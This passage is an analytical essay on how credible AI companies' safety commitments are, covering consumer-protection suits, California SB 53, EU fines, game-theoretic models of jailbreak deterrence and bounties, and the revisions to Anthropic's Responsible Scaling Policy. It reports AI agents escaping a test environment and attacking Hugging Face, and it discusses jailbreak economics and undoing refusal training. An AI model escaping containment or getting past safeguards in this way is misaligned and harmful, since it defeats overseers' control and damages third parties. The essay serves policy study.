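Patell and Guest explain why such confidence is hard to obtain. Jailbreaks still work. A rival would also have to verify both that the known systems have the promised limits and that no secret systems exist, which might require invasive monitoring of computing power. Even a successful inspection could soon be out of date, since anyone with the weights could undo the refusal training afterwards.

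The guarantee would also have to cover what the systems help to create. A model that refuses to design weapons might still contribute to research that others use to design them, or help build a successor that doesn't refuse. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to pass its restrictions on to the next one. They warn that this would be very difficult, and that it could lock in malicious principles or make it harder to correct mistakes in a system's goals.

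AI companies can already give up some smaller options permanently. Once a company has published a model's weights and others have copied them, it can't take them back, so its promise to keep that model available is credible without a penalty for breaking it. A promise never to offer a certain capability is harder to make irreversible, since the company can always train another model.

### Reputation, staff and contracts

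For most AI policies, then, R has to come from ordinary losses. Loss of reputation is the most general of these and probably the hardest to estimate. A reversal can weaken trust even in promises the company has not broken. According to GovAI, some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after it withdrew its promise to pause. How much the company loses depends on whether its customers have a better alternative. A business that considers every rival less trustworthy, or thinks their models are much worse, may complain but stay.

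Staff can make it harder for a company to go back on a policy, partly because they often learn of a reversal before anyone else. GovAI notes that Anthropic's employees can report possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy through an anonymous channel, which makes a quiet breach riskier. Employees can also resign, which harms the company most when rivals are competing to hire them. But this only deters a company if its employees care about the particular rule, and over several years it can replace them with people who don't.

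A contract gives a particular party a claim if the company changes course. For example, a company could promise a customer a refund if it ever relaxed its rules on the use of the customer's data, and both would then know roughly what the change would cost. Usage policies, however, mostly bind the customer and leave the company free to revise them. The party with the claim can also waive it for a payment, like the third party in the house sale. Contracts therefore work better for rules that protect the customer than for rules that protect people outside the contract.

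### Consumer-protection law

Regulators can penalise a company for misleading the public even without a contract. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US federal consumer law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency was also seeking testimony. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models, although a subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing.

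In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

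The complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state wants money and a court order to stop the risky activities. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The court has not ruled on the allegations, but a win for the state would show that a company can pay heavily for a reassuring statement about its own testing.

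Laws against deception penalise a gap between words and conduct. A company that announces it is dropping a rule before acting differently is usually much harder to accuse of misleading anyone. These laws therefore deter companies from breaking a policy in secret much more than from changing it openly.

### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, makes large developers' safety frameworks binding. A violation can cost up to $1 million, depending on its severity (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September of breaking the law at least three times.

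The accusation concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to comply with the law. In it, the company committed to assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Forlini reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any tiers.

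OpenAI did assess the models under its older Preparedness Framework and placed Astra in the highest category for cyber risk. The Midas Project objects that this framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law.

A $1 million fine would hardly change the surveillance example. It would raise the loss on discovery from $130 million to $131 million, so secrecy would become unprofitable at a 76.3% chance of discovery instead of 76.9%. Even three maximum fines would be small compared with the contract. The law probably deters secrecy more by giving outsiders a standard to check conduct against and the attorney general grounds to investigate, which can lead to larger losses of customers and goodwill.

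Senate Bill 53 also lets a company amend its own framework. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement makes it harder to change a rule quietly, but a company can still change one if it is willing to explain why.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it became law, but in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it asked for a tougher version (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have been trying to repair its reputation. The request also makes sense as bargaining, since a stricter law would raise the cost of going back on a policy for OpenAI's large rivals as well as for OpenAI.

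New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. As amended, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's penalties are much larger. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it sets out a way to comply with the EU AI Act, which would still bind a company that withdrew from the code. The safety chapter asks developers of the most advanced models to write a framework and carry it out. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that break the Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million. Adding that to the surveillance example raises the expected cost of a secret breach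 from $65 million to $215 million, well above the $100 million gain.

### Whether enforcement makes promises vaguer

If a regulator can fine a company for breaking its own rules, the company has a reason to write fewer rules or vaguer ones. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that under the California law companies alone choose what the rules are. His group's case against OpenAI depends on a precise promise to assign tiers. If OpenAI had promised only to consider the four risks, the group would have had a much weaker case.

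Companies seem to keep their legal promises separate from their other plans. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework to *Fortune* as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific regulations. GovAI notes that Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. This lets a company put its more ambitious goals where regulators have a harder time enforcing them.

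The evidence that policies are getting vaguer is weak, however. OpenAI's legally required framework covers loss of control, which the Midas Project says the voluntary one omits, and its system of tiers is specific enough for a nonprofit to notice that the tiers were missing. Separate documents may also just be a convenient way to meet different legal requirements. And companies made very vague promises before any of these laws existed.

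### What the White House commitments show

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple signed on in 2024. The commitments included testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. The White House did not set up a mechanism to monitor compliance.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, gave enough evidence that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. They attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, one of which is to "empower" trust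 and safety teams.

OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and only Anthropic documented a programme to detect insider threats.

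The weakest commitment was the security of model weights, on which eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. The individual scores support the lower figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Google and Amazon can have met only one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48, or about 17%. The second weakest commitment was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34.4%.

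These scores measure what companies chose to document, so they don't prove whether a company kept its promises. A company may have kept a promise and still scored zero. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and they may have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret. Most companies also got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, even though half of the sixteen made no models that produce them. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, but Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

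The scores are even less informative about the reversal test, because they don't measure what a company gave up to earn a point. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, because companies want to advertise their products. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing. If so, a high score may mean that G was close to zero, and a company with almost no revocation cost could have earned it. A better test would be a case where a company turned down a large contract or delayed a valuable model because of its published rule.

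## Judging a refusal to bargain with jailbreakers

An AI company has almost nothing to gain by helping someone make a nerve agent, so its refusal easily passes the reversal test. It is less clear whether announcing the refusal discourages people from trying to get round it. Governments claim that nobody will bother to take hostages if everyone knows the government never gives in to kidnappers. Researchers have studied that claim for decades, and their results help in judging the similar claim about jailbreakers.

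### What AI companies have announced

No major lab appears to have announced that it does "not negotiate" with people who try to break its models' rules, but some have published limits that come close to this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out what the company calls red-line principles. It also ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of the developer who built the product, and the developer's above the user's. Developers and users can customise the model's behaviour only within OpenAI's top-level rules. Some of the red lines restrict OpenAI itself, including a promise never to use system messages, the standing instructions it gives a model, to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity on purpose.

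Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes hard constraints, which hold whatever the user says. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* notes that many other parts offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules.

These documents describe what the models should do, but they don't guarantee that nobody can make them do otherwise. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic maintains safeguards against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. These include classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous exchanges), rewards for people who report weaknesses, and research into what attackers are doing. Anthropic expects the safeguards to keep meeting its standard but says it can't make guarantees about attackers who continually adapt. AI companies also close the accounts of people who break their rules, and OpenAI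 and Anthropic decline to offer their services in some countries, including China.

### When a pledge not to concede deters

*To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) uses a simple game to work out when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating with hostage-takers. As *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) describes the game, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which determines how likely a hostage-taking is to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to attack. If they seize hostages, the government either gives in or refuses.

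This example, with invented payoffs, shows how a pledge to refuse terrorists' demands could deter attacks. Suppose half of all attacks succeed in seizing hostages. A seizure is worth 10 to the terrorists if the government gives in, and 2 if it refuses, because they still get publicity. A failed attack is worth −4. If they expect the government to give in half the time, a seizure is worth 6 on average, so an attack is worth 1 (half of 6 minus half of 4). If they are certain that the government will refuse, an attack is worth −1, so they don't attempt it. They are deterred whenever they think the chance of a concession is below 25%.

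Now suppose publicity is worth 5 instead of 2. An attack is then worth 0.5 even to terrorists who believe the pledge completely, so the government would have to rely on protection instead, by reducing the chance of a successful seizure to below 44%. This would not deter a group that regards a failed attack as a gain, for instance because it values martyrdom.

The pledge is also hard to keep. A government makes it without knowing who the hostages will be, and if the terrorists capture someone important enough, refusing may be worse for it than conceding. Sandler and Arce point out that the Reagan administration traded arms for American hostages in 1985 and 1986, and that Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren seized at Maalot in 1974. Both governments had said they would never do this. Sandler and Arce conclude that a government would need something like a constitutional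 amendment or a heavy penalty to stop itself from giving in, which is the purpose the forfeit served in the house sale.

### What the kidnapping data show

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) tested the theory on kidnapping records from three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. It used a statistical model that estimates when the rate of kidnapping changed. The paper estimated that terrorists' success in winning concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013.

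Jenkins (2018) was more sceptical in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the research organisation RAND. The database Jenkins used lists 356 Americans kidnapped by terrorists and other groups between 1970 and 2016, along with 149 cases involving British citizens, 143 involving French citizens and 108 involving Germans. The American and British governments have the clearest policies against concessions, while France and Germany reportedly pay. The United States adopted its policy in 1973, but the number of Americans kidnapped, after falling from 78 in the 1970s to 66 in the 1980s, rose to 118 in the 1990s.

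Jenkins doesn't treat these figures as proof that the policy fails. They cover only about eight kidnappings a year on average, and Americans may be frequent victims because there are so many of them abroad or because of their government's foreign policy. The policy has also been far from consistent. Someone made a concession in 23.1% of the cases involving American hostages from 1978 to 2000, and in 10.7% from 2001 to 2013. Kidnappers may therefore not believe the policy, and some may never have heard of it. Others may not care, because they want publicity or expect the victim's family to pay.

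Two other studies that Jenkins reviews, one from West Point in 2015 and one from the think tank New America in 2017, found no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage, but the policy does seem to affect what happens to hostages. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* found that 43% of American hostages had died, remained in captivity or were unaccounted for, compared with 19% of all Western hostages.

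These findings conflict less than they seem to. Brandt and colleagues asked whether concessions lead to more kidnappings later, while the other two studies mainly compared nationalities. If kidnappers seize whichever foreigners they can find, a ransom paid for one hostage could encourage kidnapping in general without making that hostage's compatriots more likely to be the next victims. The evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that a pledge to refuse deters it is much weaker, a distinction Jenkins also draws. Catching the kidnappers and breaking up their organisations seems to have reduced kidnapping most.

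### Why jailbreaking is different

A kidnapper who wants a ransom has to seize someone and then get somebody to pay. In the hostage example, the pledge not to concede worked on the second step, by reducing the expected chance of a concession from one half to zero. A jailbreaker only has to get the model to give a forbidden answer. Nobody at the company has to decide to concede anything, so there is no chance of a concession for a pledge to reduce.

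Part of the bargaining analogy still applies within a conversation. If a model judged every argument on its merits, a user could in effect bargain with it by offering one reason after another. A hard constraint removes the model's authority to give way, much as a board can limit what its agent may pay for a house. Users who expect the constraint to hold have no reason to spend time on better arguments. But whether it holds depends on how well the training worked, and anyone with an account can test that.

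Most jailbreakers are also anonymous, so a company can rarely catch and punish them, which is what worked best against kidnappers. A jailbreaker who fails loses a few minutes and perhaps an account, rather than risking prison or death as a kidnapper does. But refusing to bargain is much easier for a company than for a government, because the company has no hostage to lose. An overly strict rule hurts legitimate users, such as scientists whose harmless questions resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers, so it does negotiate, though only with people who identify themselves. A blanket announcement that it doesn't negotiate would discourage the people it wants to hear from.

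Jailbreakers also know whose model they are attacking, whereas kidnappers may not know a victim's nationality until later, so jailbreakers can more easily move to a weaker target. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) report in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* that after American and other airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, hijackings fell steeply over the next three years, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose, and the kidnappings that replaced hijackings caused more casualties. Similarly, strengthening embassies led to fewer attacks on embassy grounds and more on diplomats elsewhere.

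A company that drives jailbreakers to a competitor has solved its own problem, but the public is safer only if the competitor's model is better protected or less useful to the jailbreakers. Bans on whole countries have the same weakness. They make access harder for everyone in the country, the vast majority of whom would never misuse the model, while people with dangerous aims can use an open-weight model instead.

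### When trying stops paying

A person who cares only about the result will keep trying to break a model's rules as long as

pV > c

where p is the chance that a try succeeds, V is what success is worth and c is the cost of a try. Suppose that success is worth $1,000 and a try costs $1 in time and fees. (These figures are invented too.) Trying pays as long as more than one try in 1,000 succeeds. If the chance is 1%, the person can expect to need about 100 tries, at a cost of $100. Any single try will almost certainly fail, but 300 tries will produce at least one success about 95% of the time.

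Suppose the company now closes the person's account after one try in five, and replacing the account costs $20. This raises the average cost of a try from $1 to $5, so trying pays only if the chance of winning the $1,000 is above 0.5%. The person still has a 1% chance and carries on. If the company also improved its safeguards and cut the chance to 0.4%, the person would stop. The improvement would not have been enough without the bans, because a 0.4% chance of $1,000 is worth $4 and a try would have cost only $1.

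Announcing that the company will never give in changes none of these three quantities. The announcement may lead some people to underestimate p and never start. But people can easily test their estimate of p, and those who succeed can tell others.

Jailbreakers also differ in how much they want to succeed. If each try costs $5, somebody who values success at $100,000 will continue until the chance of success per try falls below one in 20,000. A measure that discourages most people may therefore have no effect on the few who matter most. A large crowd can also succeed even when each person is unlikely to. If 10,000 people each make one try with a one in 10,000 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. These calculations simplify by treating tries as independent, when in fact attackers learn from their failures and companies fix the weaknesses they find.

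Some people enjoy trying to jailbreak a model or want the reputation that comes with it. If an attempt is worth $2 to someone and costs $1, that person will try even with no chance of success, like the terrorists who wanted publicity. A boast that nobody can persuade the model to break its policy might encourage these people to try.

### Security games and the price of deterrence

Companies can do more about p and c than about V, but doing so costs money. Researchers use security games to study how best to spend it. In these leader–follower games, a defender commits to a way of using limited protection, and an attacker sees this and responds. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such models to plan patrols. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using them to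 decide which training data to audit, where to concentrate a model's safety tests, and which models to trust with which tasks. As a precaution, they assume that attackers can see the whole strategy, though they acknowledge that attackers usually can't. They also acknowledge that nobody has good estimates of the payoffs, and that it is difficult to learn how attackers behave from limited data.

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models a single conversation in which the attacker gets a payoff of 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else. The attacker loses nothing by failing, so any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile.

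*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives attacks a cost, which makes deterrence possible. The defender moves first, investing in searching for weaknesses before anyone exploits them and in repairing the system after someone has. The attacker sees both investments and chooses how much effort to put into searching. The two then race to find the weakness, and an attacker who finds it first benefits until the defender repairs the system.

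Let m be the rate at which the defender finds weaknesses and μ the rate at which it repairs a compromised system, so that a compromise lasts 1/μ on average. The attacker gains v for each unit of time that the compromise lasts, finds weaknesses at a rate r for each unit of effort, and pays c for each unit of effort. The first small amount of effort brings in vr/(mμ) per unit. Further effort brings in less and less, so if the first amount isn't worth its cost, none is. The attacker therefore gives up when

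mμ ≥ vr/c.

Majumdar and Chavan illustrate this with v = 4 and the other four quantities equal to 1. The right-hand side is then 4 and the left-hand side is 1, so the attacker searches, and wins the race half the time. The defender could deter the attacker by doubling both its rates or quadrupling one of them. It could also leave both rates alone and make attacks four times as costly, and account bans might help with that.

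Deterrence may not be worth its cost, however. Suppose the defender can't speed up repairs and loses 8 for each unit of time that a compromise lasts. At its current discovery rate of 1, its expected loss is 4. To deter the attacker it has to raise the rate to 4, which costs 3.6 if each extra unit costs 1.2. A rate of about 2.78 is better still, because it costs about 2.13 and leaves an expected loss of about 1.33, for a total of 3.47. At that rate the attacker keeps searching and succeeds one time in six. In this example, full deterrence is the best choice only if a unit of discovery costs 1 or less, and the defender should buy no extra discovery if a unit costs more than 2.

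A company in this position could publish an absolute limit and mean it, while spending an amount it knows will let some attackers through. The attacker in the model responds to how fast the company finds and fixes weaknesses, not to the wording of the rule. Outsiders judging how firm a limit is would therefore learn more from figures on discovery and repair than from the text, though attackers could use those figures too.

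Majumdar and Chavan use illustrative numbers that they did not fit to real attacks. Their game has just one attacker, who knows the defender's capabilities, and it leaves out the harm that stricter safeguards do to legitimate users. Most importantly here, it assumes that an attacker's gain grows with the time before a repair. That fits someone who is using a model to run a long fraud, but not someone who wants a single set of instructions for a weapon. A repair made an hour later can't take those instructions back, so only prevention helps in that case.

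### Whether a company can find every weakness

Majumdar and Chavan also prove that a company could eventually close every gap by finding and repairing weaknesses one after another, if the list of possible attacks is fixed and finite. The proof also requires that every remaining attack always has some minimum chance of discovery, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. With 1,000 possible attacks and at least a 1% chance of finding each remaining one in every round of testing, the company can be 95% sure of having dealt with all of them after 991 rounds.

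The company needs far fewer rounds of testing if each repair stops a whole family of attacks. Suppose each round picks one of the 1,000 attacks at random. If each repair stops only the attack that prompted it, the company needs about 7,485 rounds on average to stop them all. If the attacks fall into ten families of 100 and each repair stops a whole family, it needs about 29.

However, new attacks become possible as models accept longer conversations and use more tools. The company can still expect to deal with any particular attack eventually, but some may always remain, and a persistent attacker needs only one.

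### Bounties

Companies do bargain with some of the people who break their models' rules. A bug bounty is a published offer to pay anyone who reports a weakness. In Majumdar and Chavan's terms, it is a way to buy a higher discovery rate. Someone who has found a jailbreak can report it, use it, sell it or show it off, and will report it if the reward is worth more to them than the alternatives. In the earlier example, a $2,000 reward would persuade the person who values a jailbreak at $1,000, but not the one who values it at $100,000.

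Some finders might try to use a jailbreak first and report it afterwards. If the company pays only the first person to report each weakness, they risk losing the reward by waiting. If there is a 30% chance that someone else will report it within a week, a week's delay costs an average of $600 of the $2,000 reward. The risk grows as more people take part.

A ransom and a bounty both encourage people to look for opportunities, but a bounty also buys information that the company can use to block the attack, whereas a ransom leaves the kidnappers free to use the same method again. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler warn that rewarding terrorists for peaceful behaviour may increase both their peaceful and their violent activities, because the reward gives them more resources. Bounties could similarly fund a recipient's next attack. The risk seems smaller with bounties because many bounty hunters never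 intended any harm, but nobody appears to have measured it.

The theory of no-concession pledges fits well when a finder demands ten times the published reward and threatens to release the jailbreak otherwise. Unlike an ordinary jailbreaker, this person needs the company to concede. A fixed list of rewards helps the company refuse, because paying one person more would encourage every later finder to hold out. But the pledge has the same weaknesses as a government's pledge not to concede to hostage-takers. If the jailbreak is dangerous enough, the company will be tempted to pay, as a government is when the hostage is important, and a finder who mainly wants attention may publish anyway.

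The company's bargaining position also depends on its alternatives to a deal. Anthropic has set itself the goal of internal testing that outdoes the bounty hunters. Meeting that goal would strengthen its position, because an outsider can't charge much for a weakness that the company's own staff would probably have found within days.

### Whether a published rule helps attackers aim

Publishing a limit tells attackers little they don't already know or couldn't easily find out. They already know that companies prohibit the gravest uses, such as making nerve agents, and they can roughly locate less obvious limits by asking the model questions and seeing when it refuses. Keeping limits secret would therefore slow attackers down only slightly, and it would leave honest users unsure of what they may do.

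Publishing how the company detects violations is riskier. Kim and colleagues warn that if audits follow a predictable pattern, even a limited leak can give attackers enough information to avoid them, which is one reason to make some checks random. Anthropic publishes the kinds of safeguard it uses but removes sensitive details from its reports, and this seems a reasonable compromise.

How useful a rule is to attackers also depends on what the model has to judge. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that decisions about hacking requests should not depend on the user's stated purpose, because malicious users can hide theirs. If a rule allows certain help "for research", attackers learn to say they are doing research. Linder and colleagues propose that companies instead judge the technical content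 of a request, including how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm could follow, and how often legitimate defenders need such help. An attacker who reads such a rule learns that the request itself has to be less dangerous, which is what the company wants. Linder and colleagues add that companies need to watch for harm that builds up over many requests, since judging each request separately can miss it.

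## Judging responsible scaling thresholds

Jailbreakers respond to how well a company's safeguards work, whatever the company has announced. A rival developer has to plan around what the company will do months from now, so a believable promise to stop at a threshold could change the rival's plans. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023 and withdrew it 29 months later. Several people involved have since explained themselves in public, which makes it possible to see what the promise achieved and why it failed.

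### The promise and its escape clauses

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with required safeguards. The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would reach them. Anthropic said in its 2023 announcement that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

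Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had an escape clause from the start. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, had a much wider clause in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because it would be adding little to the total risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

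The wider clause may have been better at discouraging a race. If Anthropic would pause whatever anyone else did, a careless rival could expect to pull ahead. Under version 2.0, the same rival should have expected Anthropic to keep going, so it had less to gain from carelessness, but only if it had noticed the clause.

The evaluation group METR had suggested a more demanding escape clause in 2023, while developing the idea of such policies with Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0. Karnofsky (2026) quotes METR's wording in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A company could continue scaling only after exhausting other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Few companies would want to say that, so the requirement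 would deter them from using the clause.

Anthropic also relaxed individual requirements without invoking an escape clause. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists several examples. Version 2.0 lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. Version 2.1 dropped a promise to have tests ready for the next safety level by the time the company developed models at the current level. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, the same month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

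Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It said, for instance, that testing every three months had left too little time to improve the tests. Its additions included a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Still, a rival reading the changelog could reasonably suspect that Anthropic would change a requirement rather than delay a model to meet it.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

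Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from 24 February, removed the company's commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did, and with it the promise to pause. The thresholds remained, but the strictest safeguards attached to them became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. It added the Roadmap, the Risk Reports and three commitments that depend on competitors.

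A new procedure serves roughly the same purpose as the old escape clause. Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, yet go ahead partly because its rivals' models would pose that risk anyway. It must then publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic also needs explicit approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. These requirements make it slightly harder to continue, but nobody outside Anthropic's own governance can refuse permission.

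Anthropic revised the policy four more times in less than five months. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, ended the guarantee that all regular-clearance staff would get fully unredacted Risk Reports. That version was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

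### Three promises that depend on competitors

The competitor commitments are the part of the policy closest to bargaining, because they make Anthropic's conduct depend on what rivals do. Two of these commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Commitment | When it applies | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
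| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

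Anthropic promises to delay if it is in the lead, but a rival would find it hard to trigger that promise. Developers keep many of their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close. A rival that wanted Anthropic to slow down would have to prove how far behind it was, which few companies would want their investors to see. The rival also could not verify that the promise still applied, because it lapses when Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

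Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors binds it only if all of them are careful. Suppose, for illustration, that four rivals matter and that each has an independent 70% chance of providing strong evidence of safety. The chance that all four do so is about 24%. Even if one rival does everything asked of it, the chance that Anthropic is bound is only about 34%, because the other three must do the same.

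A single rival can trigger Anthropic's promise to adopt better safeguards by publishing a good one and showing that it takes few resources to implement. But Anthropic also gives up the least by keeping this promise. The rival may be able to see whether Anthropic adopted the safeguard, but not whether it made a significant effort to do so.

Karnofsky describes these commitments as a signal of intentions and says that solving the coordination problem would take a different mechanism. He thinks a stricter rule, under which Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence that rivals were taking care, could commit the company to a major sacrifice that nobody thought was a good idea. He does expect Anthropic to publish, or offer to share privately, any strong evidence it finds that its models are safe from misalignment. If every developer did that, the promise to match them would become much easier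 to trigger.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promises to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's commitments, by contrast, can become stricter when a rival is careful. OpenAI's clause is easier to trigger, since a release is public and one careless company is enough.

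Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, has a vaguer condition. The company presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do. It doesn't specify how many others or which ones, so a rival cannot work out what it would have to do to change Google DeepMind's decision.

### What the pledge changed

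The policy's clearest effects were inside Anthropic. Karnofsky calls it a forcing function, a public goal that pushes a company to do work it would otherwise postpone. He believes that without it Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized the necessary classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. The rest of the work was spread over many departments. Engineers had to build the classifiers into products, other staff had to handle complaints and exemption requests, and partners that sold the models had to run the same protections. A published goal with the leadership's backing made it harder for any one department to put this work off.

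Karnofsky is less sure about security. The policy led Anthropic to invest in protecting its model weights, for example by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. He worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements as a result. For the higher safety levels, the pressure to improve security mostly disappeared. People generally understood those levels to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that within about two years without pausing development or doing something with a similar effect. With no reachable target, staff could either pursue long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

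He concludes that a goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The Roadmap gives this idea some support. Anthropic met its goal of outdoing the bounty hunters about three months early, with no threat of a pause to motivate it. But Anthropic chose that goal partly because it expected to reach it, and its own staff judged the result.

Even the success against jailbreaks is disputed. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Karnofsky published his essay, replied there that someone could break basically any model with roughly ten hours of effort, which would barely delay anyone seriously trying to build a biological weapon. Habryka added that he might be wrong, since he had spent only about five hours on the question.

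OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed Anthropic with similar frameworks, but they may have had reasons other than Anthropic's example. Anthropic published its policy shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit, when political interest in regulating AI was near its peak. Although many companies now set conditions for halting development, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind matched Anthropic's promise by promising to pause if Anthropic did. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a lone pause as an opportunity. Even a credible promise to pause could not have restrained such a rival.

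### The incentive not to declare a threshold

Anthropic decides whether its own models have crossed a threshold, so a severe consequence for crossing one gives it a reason to decide that they haven't.

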